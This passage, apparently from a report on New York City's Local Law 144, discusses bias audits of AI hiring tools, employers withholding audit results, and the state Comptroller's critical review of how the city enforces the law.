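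When employers withhold audit results, they undermine the framework's condition that the public can see the outcome. In Lam and colleagues' procedure, the auditor publishes the report, whereas the New York law leaves publication to the employer. If auditors had to publish every completed audit, employers could not hide bad results, although some would probably not commission an audit at all.

Employers had also used the 2% rule for small groups to leave out 20% of the impact ratios, most of which concerned indigenous people. Under Lam and colleagues' criteria, the auditor would at least see those groups' rates, but the criteria do not clearly require the public report to include them.

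### Official scrutiny and later work

New York State's Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 in December 2025. It covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. He called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the city's consumer and worker protection department handled complaints and checked compliance, as the law firm DLA Piper reported in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

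The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate. The instances are described as potential because employers' discretion makes a violation hard to establish from outside. The Comptroller's office said, in a summary reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), that the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Applicants most need a regulator in those cases, since they have no way of knowing that software screened them.

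The audit included 13 recommendations, and the city promised improvements. Better auditing criteria do not help applicants if employers never commission an audit, and the audit's findings support Lam and colleagues' warning that a criterion audit works only if regulators enforce the law and someone oversees the auditors.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected and analysed the audit documents that employers had published under the law. Lam and colleagues had hoped that public criteria and results would let people compare their method with others. New York has no central register of audits, so anyone who wants to make that comparison must first track down the reports.

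BABL AI's method has also received some attention in Britain. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025), a report on turning AI assurance into a profession, cites the firm's case study on hiring audits. The institute examined whether market incentives could professionalise the field in place of formal regulation, and concluded that organisations would need shared definitions and practices, according to Computer Weekly's article *Ada Lovelace*. Lam and colleagues had offered one set of definitions, but had also described how the market can reward lenient auditors. Shared standards would make lenient audits easier to recognise, but clients would still need a reason to pay for strict ones.
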